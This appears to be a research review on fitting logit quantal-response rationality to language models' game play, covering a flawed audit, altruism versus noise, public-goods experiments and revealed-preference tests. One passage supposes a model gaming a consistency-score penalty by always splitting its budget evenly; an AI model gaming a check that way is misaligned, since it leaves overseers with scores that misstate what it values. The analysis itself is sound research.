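Each reply could use at most 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, often ran out before it produced an answer. When that happened, the parser, which extracts a move from each reply, recorded a default claim of 1 and threshold of 5 without reporting an error. It recorded these defaults for 1,274 of Kimi's 1,280 moves and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's 1,280. The λ originally reported for these two models therefore mostly measured the parser's default.

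The defaults also created the apparent convergence. A claim of 1 is never a bluff, so adding more of these claims in later rounds pulled the average bluffing rate down towards the target of 0.34. The target itself was wrong, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived it from payoffs that differed from the software's. In the equilibrium of the game as played, players with a number of 3 or less bluff two thirds of the time. In a separate auction game, the parser's default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned nothing appeared to bid perfectly.

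#### What the remaining estimates predict

Five models gave enough usable replies to estimate λ. The last two columns of the table cover decisions about whether to bluff with a number of 3 or less. They give the geometric mean of the probabilities that each fitted rule assigned to the model's actual decisions in games left out of the fit.

| | λ | Bluffing rate | Constant rate | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
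| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 11% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 29% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 71% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 63% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.50 |

A constant bluffing rate, which ignores the player's number, predicts every model's decisions better than QRE does. QRE predicts them hardly better than a coin toss because its λ, refitted to these decisions alone, drops to zero or close to it. The model with the highest λ in the table also bluffs least, far below the equilibrium rate of two thirds. Claude Haiku's overall rate is near equilibrium, but it bluffs with the wrong numbers. It bluffs 50 per cent of the time with a 1 and 88 per cent with a 3, while an equilibrium player always bluffs with a 1 and never with a 3.

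The positive values in the table come from fitting λ to all claims from 1 to 6. They may be positive partly because the prompt forbade claims below the player's number. The software allowed these claims and scored them as honest, but they are poor moves because a higher honest claim wins more often. A model that followed the instruction would therefore avoid some bad moves and get a higher λ without comparing payoffs.

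When Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran their estimator on simulated logit players, it recovered the correct λ from as few as 18 games, so sample size was not the problem. They now treat the estimates as descriptive statistics that depend on the payoff scale, and no longer compare them with human λ values. Multiplying λ by the average payoff difference removes the dependence on units and gives 1.77 for Claude Haiku and 3.80 for GPT-4o-mini, but it doesn't improve the predictions.

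#### Wording and temperature

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also described the bluffing game in three ways meant to be equivalent. With the original wording, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 per cent of the time when its number was 3 or less. With a formal description it bluffed 67 per cent of the time, and with a minimal one 65 per cent. Claude Haiku stayed between 58 and 59 per cent throughout. The descriptions differed in more than tone, because only the original used the word "bluff" and the other two displayed the range of permitted claims in each round. Each figure comes from only ten games, but the change for GPT-4o-mini is far too large to be chance. (The first version had reported no bluffing at all with the new wordings, because the analysis program treated missing data as zeros.)

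Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran all the main games at a temperature of 1, so they could not separate a model's response to payoffs from the effect of the sampling setting. A small test with Claude Haiku found bluffing rates of 57, 65, 50 and 55 per cent at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. If one difference in scores determined all of its bluffs, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 would multiply the log odds by 3.3 and raise a rate of 55 per cent to 67. But the rate at a temperature of 1 is uncertain, so the calculation allows anything from about 36 to 88 per cent at 0.3. They conclude that separating the two effects would require the models' token scores.

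#### Why steady cooperation gave a λ of zero

The study also included a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 15 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player 0. The models cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of their genuine replies. That is far from random, yet Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a λ of 0, the value for random play, for all six models whose λ they could estimate.

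The condition for the best λ explains this. Suppose everyone cooperates 92 per cent of the time and utility is the points from the current round. Cooperating is then worth 0.92 × 3 = 2.76 and defecting is worth 0.92 × 5 + 0.08 × 1 = 4.68. The models' choices earn 2.91 on average, while a coin toss would earn 3.72. No positive λ predicts earnings below those of a coin toss. The logit formula would fit the 92 per cent exactly at λ = −1.27, but the estimator searched only from 0 to 5 and stopped at 0. The same arithmetic gives upper limits on λ of about 0.002 for 1,050 choices and 0.001 for 1,650, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun report.

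A λ of zero here means that points from the current round are a wrong or incomplete utility function. The models may give weight to the other player's points. They may also expect defection to end the cooperation, since the prompt did not reveal when the game would end. If the partner cooperates until someone defects and then always defects, defecting gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating is then a best response until the last round, but the estimator treats each round as a separate game and counts all cooperation as a mistake.

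In the first version, the parser recorded 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves as defections because the model had returned nothing. Its rationality score in this game, a λ of 1.10, was higher than those of all six models that did answer, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun saw strategic timing in its defections.

### Where the noise comes from

Some noise probably reflects the difficulty of the decision. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that, across a large set of two-player games, how well people respond to payoffs and anticipate others depends on the complexity of the game. If so, a λ fitted to easy games will overstate people's precision in hard ones, and no single value will describe a person across both.

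Other apparent noise comes from rules that ignore the opponent. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, studied three-by-three games that each subject saw only once. They replaced random play at level 0 with a mixture of random play and four simple rules, each followed with logit errors:

- choose the action with the highest possible payoff;
- choose the action with the best worst case;
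- choose the action that can lead to the most equal payoffs;
- choose the action that can lead to the highest total payoff.

To test whether a model could recover people's preferences, Chui and colleagues treated each payoff as some number of units of a good, each worth an unknown amount v, plus a payment. The subjects saw only the resulting payoffs. The researchers knew the true v but did not use it in the estimation. QRE could estimate v inaccurately, and adding the simple rules improved the estimate. The choice of level-0 model accounted for most of the gains in prediction and estimation, and the choice of strategic model mattered less.

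In asymmetric matching pennies with k = 8, the highest-payoff and highest-total rules both favour Top, and the other two rules give a tie. A Row player who followed these rules would choose Top often whether or not it was a good response to Column, much as Foster's models did. The rules can't explain those models' play as Column, though. The models mostly played Right, but the highest-total rule favours Left and the other three give a tie.

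Imitation is another source of noise in a language model's choices. Training on text teaches a model to match how often people write different things. Suppose the text contains many records of people choosing between two actions, and 73 per cent chose the one that pays 1 more. A model that predicts these records perfectly will choose that action 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and so have a λ of 1. Its errors accurately reproduce human errors. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park et al.) makes a related assumption in its theoretical account of how language models behave in repeated decisions, which depends on how rational the people who produced the training data were.

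Two tests could help show whether a model's errors come from the difficulty of the game or from imitating people. If the game's difficulty causes the errors, giving the model the expected payoff of each action should raise λ. If the model is imitating people, describing the player as an expert or a novice should change λ even when the payoffs stay the same. Later training on human ratings makes the second test harder to interpret, because it may have changed the action frequencies the model learned from people.

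### A protocol for an interpretable λ

A researcher would need to rule out the alternatives above before interpreting λ as a model's sensitivity to payoffs.

1. State the utility function and its unit before collecting data. Report λ multiplied by a typical payoff difference as well, so that readers can compare games with different stakes.
2. Check every recorded move against the raw reply, and count an empty or cut-off reply as missing.
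3. Begin with an opponent whose behaviour is known, for example a device that plays Left with a stated probability. The researcher can then calculate expected payoffs without assuming an equilibrium. Use real opponents afterwards, and ask for the model's beliefs about them in separate runs.
4. Write several versions of each prompt, varying the labels, order and wording. Repeat each version many times and fit λ within each one before averaging.
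5. Read the probabilities of the possible answers directly if the model answers in one token. Otherwise, repeat the experiment at several temperatures and report λ for each.
6. Vary the payoff difference between two actions, including cases where it is zero or reversed. The log odds should lie on a straight line through zero, with slope λ. A curve would count against the logit form, and a line that misses zero would reveal a bias towards one action. The fit should allow negative values of λ, since these indicate a wrong utility function.
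7. Fix λ and predict choices in games that played no part in the fit. Compare the predictions with those of a constant frequency for each action and of simple rules such as picking the highest possible payoff.

At λ = 1, estimating λ with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 510 independent replies if the two actions' payoffs differ by 1. About 230 are enough if the payoffs differ by 2.4, which is close to the most informative difference.

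## Noise or concern for others as the explanation of unselfish play

A language model that cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, or gives away money it could keep, may be making a mistake about its own payoff. Or it may have an other-regarding objective, meaning a utility function that gives weight to other players' payoffs. Making fewer errors reduces cooperation in a selfish player but can increase it in an other-regarding one. Economists have been trying to tell these explanations apart in people since the 1990s, and most of their experimental designs can be adapted to language models.

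### A Prisoner's Dilemma that fits both

Suppose Ann and Bob play once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Ann thinks Bob will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating costs her 2 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, or 1 + p on average. It raises Bob's payoff by 3 if he cooperates and by 4 if he defects, or 4 − p on average. If her utility is her own payoff plus a times Bob's, her gain from cooperating is

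−(1 + p) + a(4 − p)

and under the logit rule her log odds of cooperating are λ times this gain. When a is zero the gain is negative, so a selfish player cooperates less than half the time at any positive λ. Goeree and colleagues point out in their 2018 primer that QRE can explain any rate of cooperation below one half in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate 30 per cent of the time, for example, they could be selfish with λ = 0.65, or they could have a = 0.3 and λ ≈ 4.5.

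Cooperation rates above one half rule out selfish play with logit errors but still leave a and λ undetermined. If both players cooperate 90 per cent of the time, the gain from cooperating is 3.1a − 1.9, and λ times this gain must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. Both a = 1 with λ ≈ 1.8 and a = 0.8 with λ ≈ 3.8 satisfy this, and any weight a above 0.61 fits the 90 per cent rate with some λ. In each case Ann's errors are her defections, so noise makes her look less generous than she is.

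### Payoff changes that separate them

Let c be the average payoff Ann gives up by cooperating and b the average payoff Bob gains. Her log odds of cooperating are λ(ab − c), so one game gives one equation in two unknowns, λ and a. A second game helps only if it has a different ratio of b to c. The table below shows Ann's rates of cooperation when Bob has committed to cooperating 90 per cent of the time.

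| Change to the game | a = 1, λ = 1.83 | a = 0.8, λ = 3.79 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Double all payoffs | 99% | 99% |
| Raise Ann's cost by 1 | 59% | 17% |
| Halve Bob's benefit | 35% | 8% |
| Remove Bob's benefit | 3% | 0.1% |

Doubling every payoff doubles the log odds in both columns, so an experiment that only scales all payoffs equally gives no information about a. Raising only Ann's cost separates the two players enough that 20 replies from each would usually tell them apart. Removing Bob's benefit makes a irrelevant, so λ can be estimated directly from Ann's remaining cooperation.

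The two explanations are harder to separate when two copies play each other. If both face the larger loss from cooperating, the equilibrium rates are 73 and 60 per cent instead of 59 and 17, because when the opponent cooperates less, a player loses less by cooperating and helps the opponent more. The first section's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are better for measuring a, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3, so beliefs about the opponent don't affect the choice.

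### Confusion controls in public-goods games

Public-goods games pose the same dilemma to a group. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) put subjects in groups of five and gave each subject 60 tokens a round for ten rounds. A token earned its owner 1 cent if kept, or earned each of the five members half a cent if contributed. A selfish player should therefore contribute nothing, and because contributions can't be negative, any mistake she makes looks like generosity.

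To measure the mistakes, Andreoni paid one set of 40 subjects by how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 for the lowest. Contributing then lowered a subject's rank and could not raise the group's total pay, so he counted contributions as confusion. Because seeing one's rank might itself change behaviour, he showed another 40 subjects their ranks but paid them in the ordinary way.

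Ordinary subjects contributed 44 per cent of their tokens, those who saw their ranks but were paid as usual contributed 23 per cent, and those whose pay depended on rank contributed 13 per cent. Andreoni counted every positive contribution as one cooperative move. He attributed 43 per cent of these moves to kindness and 33 per cent to confusion, and left 23 per cent as possibly either. The share attributed to confusion fell from 81 per cent in the first round to 14 per cent in the last. The undetermined share is larger if one counts tokens instead of moves, because showing subjects their ranks removed nearly half of the giving.

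Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), used a simpler control. Twenty people played in groups of four, and 32 others each played with three computers. Those 32 knew they were playing with computers and learned the computers' total contribution before choosing their own. People gave 52.8 per cent of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6 per cent when playing with computers, so Houser and Kurzban attributed about 54 per cent of giving to confusion. They acknowledge that some subjects may have disbelieved the instructions, or wanted to avoid looking greedy or to save the experimenters money. On the other hand, the computer game may have been easier to understand, which would understate confusion.

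Dividing giving into percentages due to kindness and confusion assumes that their effects add up, which they don't under the logit rule. But the average contributions in the computer and human conditions are enough to estimate λ and a, the weight on others' earnings, roughly. If every subject were the same logit player and a entered linearly, the computer condition would imply a λ of about 0.11 with payoffs in cents, and the human condition would then imply a ≈ 0.37. Houser and Kurzban kept groups together for all ten rounds, whereas Andreoni reshuffled his, so part of that 0.37 may reflect giving meant to encourage later cooperation.

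The two experiments also suggest different reasons why contributions fall over time. Andreoni suspected that kind subjects gave up when others didn't reciprocate. In Houser and Kurzban's data, giving fell from 46 to 14 per cent with computers and only from 62 to 51 with people, so a decline in confusion could explain the whole fall. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* supports this explanation. Contributions fell fastest when players were shown their own payoffs, whether or not they could see what the others gave, and more than half of the participants said they wanted to make as much money as possible. According to *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, players learn to earn more even in groups with computers that choose at random.

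Researchers still disagree about whether confusion explains cooperation in public goods games. Wang, Li and colleagues claim in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024) that at most 4 per cent of their subjects misunderstood the game after a compulsory quiz. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024) that 74 per cent of the subjects in one of the two studies still got another question wrong, which asked whether the contribution that earns a player most in a single round depends on what the others contribute. Fosgaard and Wengström object in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024) that the low figure cannot be attributed to the quiz without a comparison group that had fewer control questions.

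Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people think their own contribution can influence what others give in the same round. Such a person is maximizing her own earnings in a game she has misunderstood, so fitting a model with only a and λ will wrongly attribute her contributions to concern for others or noise.

### Estimating altruism and error together

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, varied the cost of giving separately from its benefit to others. They asked 32 students to make ten decisions, without feedback, about how many of 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each if kept, to contribute to their group. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver, so it cost her 3 cents or 1. It also paid between 2 and 12 cents to each of the one or three other members of her group.

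In groups of four where each contributed token gave the other members 2 cents each, the average contribution rose from 4.9 tokens to 10.7 when the cost of contributing a token fell from 3 cents to 1. Errors by selfish players can explain that rise, since errors become more common when they cost less. But such errors can't explain why contributions in pairs rose from 6.7 tokens to 14.5 when the partner's return per token rose from 2 cents to 12, because the contributor's cost stayed at 1 cent.

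Goeree and colleagues then fitted a logit model with a linear weight on others' earnings, the form Anderson, Goeree and Holt used in a 1998 analysis of public-goods games. They estimated a weight of 0.10 (standard error 0.01) and an error parameter of 19, which corresponds to a λ of 0.053 with payoffs in cents. The average subject would therefore give up at most 10 cents for someone else to get a dollar. At that weight, a player who made no errors would contribute in only three of the ten decisions. The students gave an average of 9.2 tokens in the other seven, contributions which count as noise in the model.

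Some of that noise is variation between people. When Goeree and colleagues estimated a weight for each student, the estimates ranged from about −0.5 to 0.45. Three students never gave anything, and a range of low weights fits their choices equally well. A linear weight also doesn't explain why students gave an average of 7.7 tokens when each token paid 6 cents to one person but 4.9 when it paid 2 cents to each of three, since the total benefit was the same.

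A third motive is "warm glow", a fixed satisfaction from giving that does not depend on how much the gift helps. It adds a constant g to the gain from cooperating, so the log odds become λ(ab + g − c). Warm glow alone fitted these data worse than altruism, and adding it to altruism did not significantly improve the fit. But in 1997 Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey had found a significant warm glow and no evidence of linear altruism.

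*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports results that are hard to reconcile with any of these models. In the standard game, a higher return on contributions lowers the giver's cost and raises the benefit to others, so models based on errors and models based on altruism both predict more giving. The experiments found no increase, even though only 2.8 per cent of participants reported not fully understanding the task and the choices were clearly not uniformly random. People who follow a rule such as "give half" would give the same amount whatever the return.

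### Passing in the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 paper on the centipede game explained passing by supposing that players see a small chance that their opponent is an altruist who always passes. Selfish players then pass at first to profit from this. Even a small chance can be enough. With the payoffs given in the second section, passing at player 1's second move in the four-move game is better than taking if player 2 then passes more than one time in seven, whether out of kindness or by mistake.

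The last move is more informative because nobody moves afterwards. If player 2 passes, she gives up 160 cents to raise player 1's payoff from 80 to 640, which an error-free player would do if she put a weight above 0.29 on player 1's payoff. If weights were distributed as Goeree, Holt and Laury estimated for their students (a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.14), about 9 per cent of people would have a weight that high. They would make up roughly 15 per cent of those who reach the last move, since some selfish players take earlier. In the experiment, 25 per cent passed. The distribution comes from a different experiment, but the calculation suggests that altruism accounts for part of the passing and errors for the rest.

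McKelvey and Palfrey also ran a six-move version, in which all the payoffs at the last move are four times as large. The weight needed to pass is still 0.29, so altruism without errors predicts no rise in taking. Logit errors alone predict a rise from 75 to 99 per cent. The observed rate was 85 per cent, between the two predictions.

Later papers left out the altruists and fitted models with errors only. Zauner did this in 1999 and McKelvey and Palfrey in 1998, and Goeree and colleagues do the same with the power version of Luce's rule. For the six-move game, their model predicts take rates of 5, 10, 16, 27, 37 and 69 per cent, while the observed rates were 0.7, 6.5, 21, 53, 73 and 85 per cent. Errors alone produce the rise but make it too gradual. Adding a few altruists would let the other players be more precise and so steepen the curve, but it would require another parameter.

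### What language models' choices show

In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's audit, language models cooperated in about 90% of their genuine moves, which is too often to explain as mistakes by players who cared only about their own payoff in the current round. But the models were playing a repeated game with a single payoff table, so the data can't show how much, if at all, they valued the other player's payoff.

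Foster's matching pennies experiment was not about altruism, but it is more useful here. Raising k from 4 to 8 increases Row's payoff at Top and Left and changes no other payoff. If Row always plays Top, Column gets 1 less by playing Left than by playing Right, and Row gets k − 1 more. A Column player with a positive weight on Row's payoff should therefore choose Left more often at k = 8, and one with a weight above 1/7 should usually choose it. None of the six models chose Left more often at k = 8, and all of them chose Right more than half the time.

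These models showed no sign of valuing the other participant's winnings in this game, although the prompt listed them. Cooperating with a 90 per cent cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma above requires a weight of at least 0.61 on the other player's winnings. A model that mostly cooperates in that game and mostly plays Right in this one can't be applying the same linear weight in both. Foster and the auditors tested different models, so the comparison is only suggestive until someone tests the same model in both games.

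*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* also suggests that errors are not the main source of cooperation. If they were, models that had become similarly precise in competitive games should also cooperate at similar rates, but their rates differ. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos offer a more direct argument against noise because they changed how cooperatively a model played by acting on one internal mechanism. Their result does not show whether that mechanism responds to the other player's payoff or only to the appearance of a cooperative situation.

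Comparing base and aligned models could help distinguish noise from concern for others. If training on human ratings adds concern for others, aligned models should cooperate more in one-shot dilemmas, and if it mainly makes selfish choices more precise, they should cooperate less. Shapira and colleagues tested such pairs only as predictors of people. They expected ratings to favour cooperative and fair behaviour, yet in one-shot games the aligned models' predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium. In bargaining and negotiation, assigning a persona made little difference to which type of model predicted people better. Base models did so in 100 of 106 comparisons with a selfish persona and 98 of 102 with a fairness-oriented one.

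In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say, so the divider's choice doesn't depend on beliefs about the opponent. Even so, the average gift is a poor measure of generosity. A selfish logit player with a λ of about 0.22 per dollar gives away $3 of $10 on average, though she most often gives nothing and gives exactly $5 only 7 per cent of the time. A model that gives $5 in 60 per cent of runs and nothing in the others has the same average, but it is clearly not making selfish logit errors. A linear weight on the other's payoff doesn't explain its play either, because with any weight below 1 each extra dollar given away is a loss. A peak at the equal split suggests a norm of fairness or a dislike of inequality.

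In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the proposed division, leaving both players with nothing. A generous offer may therefore be a selfish response to the risk of rejection, so offers alone can't distinguish the explanations. Rejections are more informative because a selfish logit player rejects any positive offer less than half the time, and a positive weight on the proposer's payoff makes rejection even rarer. A model that usually rejects low offers must be doing something else, such as punishing unfairness.

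### Norms, recognition and expected repetition

Unselfish play has several other possible causes. The table shows how each would usually respond to three changes, with the opponent's behaviour held fixed.

| Reason for cooperating | Higher cost to the player | Higher benefit to the other | Nobody receives the other's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish logit errors | Less cooperation | No change | No change |
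| Weight on the other's payoff | Less | More | Less |
| Norm or warm glow | Less, or no change | No change | Depends on whom the norm covers |
| Recognition of a famous game | No change | No change | No change |
| Expected repetition | Less | No change | No change if the other can retaliate |

A language model may have learned from text that cooperating is the admirable choice. Researchers can test this by swapping payoffs so that the action labelled "cooperate" harms the other player. A model that values the other player's payoff should switch actions, while one that follows the label should keep choosing "cooperate". Neutral labels help too, but a model may still recognize a Prisoner's Dilemma from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Unfamiliar numbers and a different story make this less likely.

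Developers also train assistants to be helpful, but a game may not make clear whether the model should help the other player or the researcher who wrote the prompt. Houser and Kurzban's subjects may similarly have wanted to save the experimenters money. Varying the stated recipient of each player's points would show whose gain affects the model's play.

Instructing a model to maximize its own points controls for confusion. If the model then defects reliably, it can identify the selfish action, so its usual cooperation is unlikely to come from misreading the payoff table. But the instruction may also make the model attend more closely to the payoffs, so a λ measured with the instruction may not hold without it.

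Cooperation can be the best choice for a selfish player who expects more rounds, and this could have been true in the audit. If the opponent responds to a first defection by always defecting, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the chance of another round is at least one half. Even if the prompt says there will be only one round, a model may play as it would in the repeated games common in its training text. Varying the stated chance of another round would show whether cooperation responds to it.

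Two copies of one model may also cooperate for selfish reasons, because each predicts that the other will make the same choice. If a model assigns probability m to a match, its expected payoff is 3m from cooperating and 5 − 4m from defecting, so a selfish player does better by cooperating when m exceeds 5/7. An experiment could test for this without changing any payoff by telling the model in some runs that its opponent is a copy, and in others that its opponent is an unrelated program that cooperates at the same rate.

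## Stochastic choice without a consistent objective

An agent playing a quantal response chooses the action with the highest utility most often, but sometimes chooses others. If an agent has no utility function, or switches between several, a researcher can still fit λ to the frequencies of its choices.

### Four sources of variable choices

Suppose an agent chooses among options A, B and C, sometimes from a pair and sometimes from all three. Its choices could vary for any of these reasons:

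- One utility plus noise: the options have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent follows the logit rule with λ = 1.
- A mixture of stable utilities: the agent follows one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each a third of the time, and never errs.
- A utility that shifts with wording: the utilities are 2, 1 and 0 under one wording and 0, 1 and 2 under another, with λ = 1 for both.
- No utility: the agent treats the same three rankings as criteria and picks the option that wins on most of them, but slips 10 per cent of the time. With all three options available the criteria tie, and it picks at random.

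| | A over B | B over C | A over C | A, B, C from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One utility plus noise | 73% | 73% | 88% | 67, 24, 9% |
| Mixture of rankings | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33, 33, 33% |
| First wording | 73% | 73% | 88% | 67, 24, 9% |
| Second wording | 27% | 27% | 12% | 9, 24, 67% |
| Majority of criteria | 90% | 90% | 10% | 33, 33, 33% |

If an agent chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least half the time. The mixture violates this condition, although each of its rankings is transitive. The majority rule violates it too, but adding up how often the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A distinguishes the rule from any mixture of rankings. A ranking can contain at most two of those preferences, so no mixture of rankings can total more than 200 per cent. The mixture here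 totals 200 per cent and the majority rule 270 per cent.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds of A over B to stay the same when C becomes available. The logit rule satisfies this condition, since the odds are about 2.7 to 1 with or without C. The mixture and the majority rule violate it. An analyst's pool of equal numbers of answers to the two wordings also violates it, because every pair splits evenly but B gets only 24 per cent of the three-way choices. A violation is evidence against the logit form, but not necessarily against a single utility, because a single utility with normally distributed shocks also violates the condition.

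Revealed-preference tests compare choices made under different budgets. Suppose Ann has 100 points to spend. When X costs 1 point and Y costs 2, she buys 20 of X and 40 of Y. When X costs 2 and Y costs 1, she buys 40 of X and 20 of Y. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 80 points, so no utility function that rises with both quantities can explain both purchases. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including longer cycles. By Sydney Afriat's theorem, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits them all.

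| | Weak stochastic transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives | GARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility plus logit noise | Passes | Passes | May fail because of noise |
| Mixture of utilities | Can fail | Can fail | Each utility passes, but the pool can fail |
| Utility that shifts with wording | Passes within a wording | Passes within a wording | May fail, especially across wordings |
| No utility | Can fail | Can fail | Can pass |

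The last entry matters most for language models. Failing a test can rule out a single utility, but an agent can pass without using one. An agent that always spends half its points on each good passes GARP, because someone maximizing the product of the two quantities would make the same choices. An agent that picks at random passes the other two tests.

### Two deterministic players who look like one noisy player

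If A's payoff is 1 higher than B's and an agent takes A 73 per cent of the time, the logit rule gives λ = 1. A population where 73 per cent always take A and 27 per cent always take B produces the same frequency. With more options, such a population can still match the logit frequencies exactly, but it needs more types of player. The derivation of the logit rule from random shocks also holds if each player draws her shocks once and keeps them.

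Repeating the question separates the two, as it does for pooled prompts, because a noisy player gives the same answer twice only 61 per cent of the time. Foster tested whether the open-weight models, when answering without reasoning, chose with the same probability across all 12 versions of each matching-pennies prompt. Foster rejected that hypothesis in 35 of 36 combinations of model, prize, role and payoff multiplier.

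### Budget choices by language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo four sets of 25 tasks in which it divided 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The pairs of goods were two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or another person, and meat or tomatoes. They ran each set 100 times, for a total of 10,000 tasks.

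They scored consistency with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far the budgets used to compare bundles must shrink before the contradictions disappear. Ann's score is 0.8 because her contradiction disappears once the comparison counts only bundles that cost less than 80 points. A score of 1 normally means that the choices satisfy GARP, though *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes an exception when a rejected bundle would have cost exactly the whole budget.

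GPT-3.5 scored higher than the 347 human subjects in a parallel experiment, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made no difference. But its scores fell significantly when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were identical. They also fell when it had to pick from 11 listed bundles. Neither change would affect a single utility over the goods.

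Later tests are similarly mixed. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), all four models were more consistent than simulated random choosers, but Llama was less consistent than people in choices about risk, while Qwen was more consistent than people in choices about sharing money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results depend on the prompt, model, version and domain.

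*Revealed Rationality* proposes training models on budget decisions, such as groceries and retirement savings, and penalizing low consistency scores. A model could avoid this penalty by always splitting its budget evenly, so a high score after such training would be weak evidence of what the model values.

### Utilities fitted to stated preferences

The strongest evidence for a single utility comes from a much wider set of choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, using 500 outcomes such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They gave each outcome x a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

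P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a probit response in which each outcome has its own amount of noise. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in larger models, and preference cycles fell below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25 per cent.

The accuracy score measures how often the fit predicts the more frequent choice in a pair. It therefore tests the order of the utilities more than the distances between them, but a quantal response depends on those distances.

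Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were strongly correlated across seven languages, different option labels, rephrased questions and prompts filled with software code. The order of the options still mattered in some close comparisons. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders improved their predictions. A constant bias towards A would produce the same answers, because it would decide the choice only when the utilities are close.

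#### Changing the question

Models' stated preferences change less when a question is reworded than when it asks for the same preference in another form. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a person's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels. One question asked for the most this person would pay for an item, and the other asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the person would pay at most $200 for a room that costs $150, and at most $260 for one that costs $180, raising the second room's price by $30 should make the two equally attractive.

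Ford and colleagues let each item take any dollar value, but no set of values fitted all of a model's average answers. They asked each question 15 times, so the mismatch is not just sampling noise. The best fit was typically off by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two question types differed significantly in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 13 per cent.

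These results are compatible with the orderly rankings in *Utility Engineering*, because a model can rank options consistently while giving incoherent distances between them. This is a problem for λ, which multiplies those distances. However, the models were judging for someone else, and the test assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to that person. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. They point out that people's stated willingness to pay depends on framing too, although gross violations of transitivity are rare once one allows for noise.

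#### Preferences that don't motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether fitted utilities predict anything outside the choice task. The utilities they fitted to seven models predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Work for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work for one it ranked low in 51.2 per cent of comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6).

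The models could have done better work, since their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons when they were asked directly for effort. The promised outcome also had some effect, because work for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no sponsor. The models may not have believed that the sponsor would pay, but they could also have doubted the imaginary outcomes used to estimate their utilities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), however, reports that preferences inferred from choices between actions with uncertain outcomes described later actions substantially better than stated preferences did.

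### Why behaviour underdetermines the objective

Perhaps more data would settle which utility an agent has and which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone never can. They write about inferring human preferences, but the argument applies to any agent:

1. An observer can at best learn the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation.
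2. The policy results from an objective and a planner. The planner is whatever turns objectives into behaviour, including all the agent's biases.
3. For any objective, some planner produces the observed policy. One such planner ignores the objective and always produces that policy. Behaviour therefore excludes no objective.
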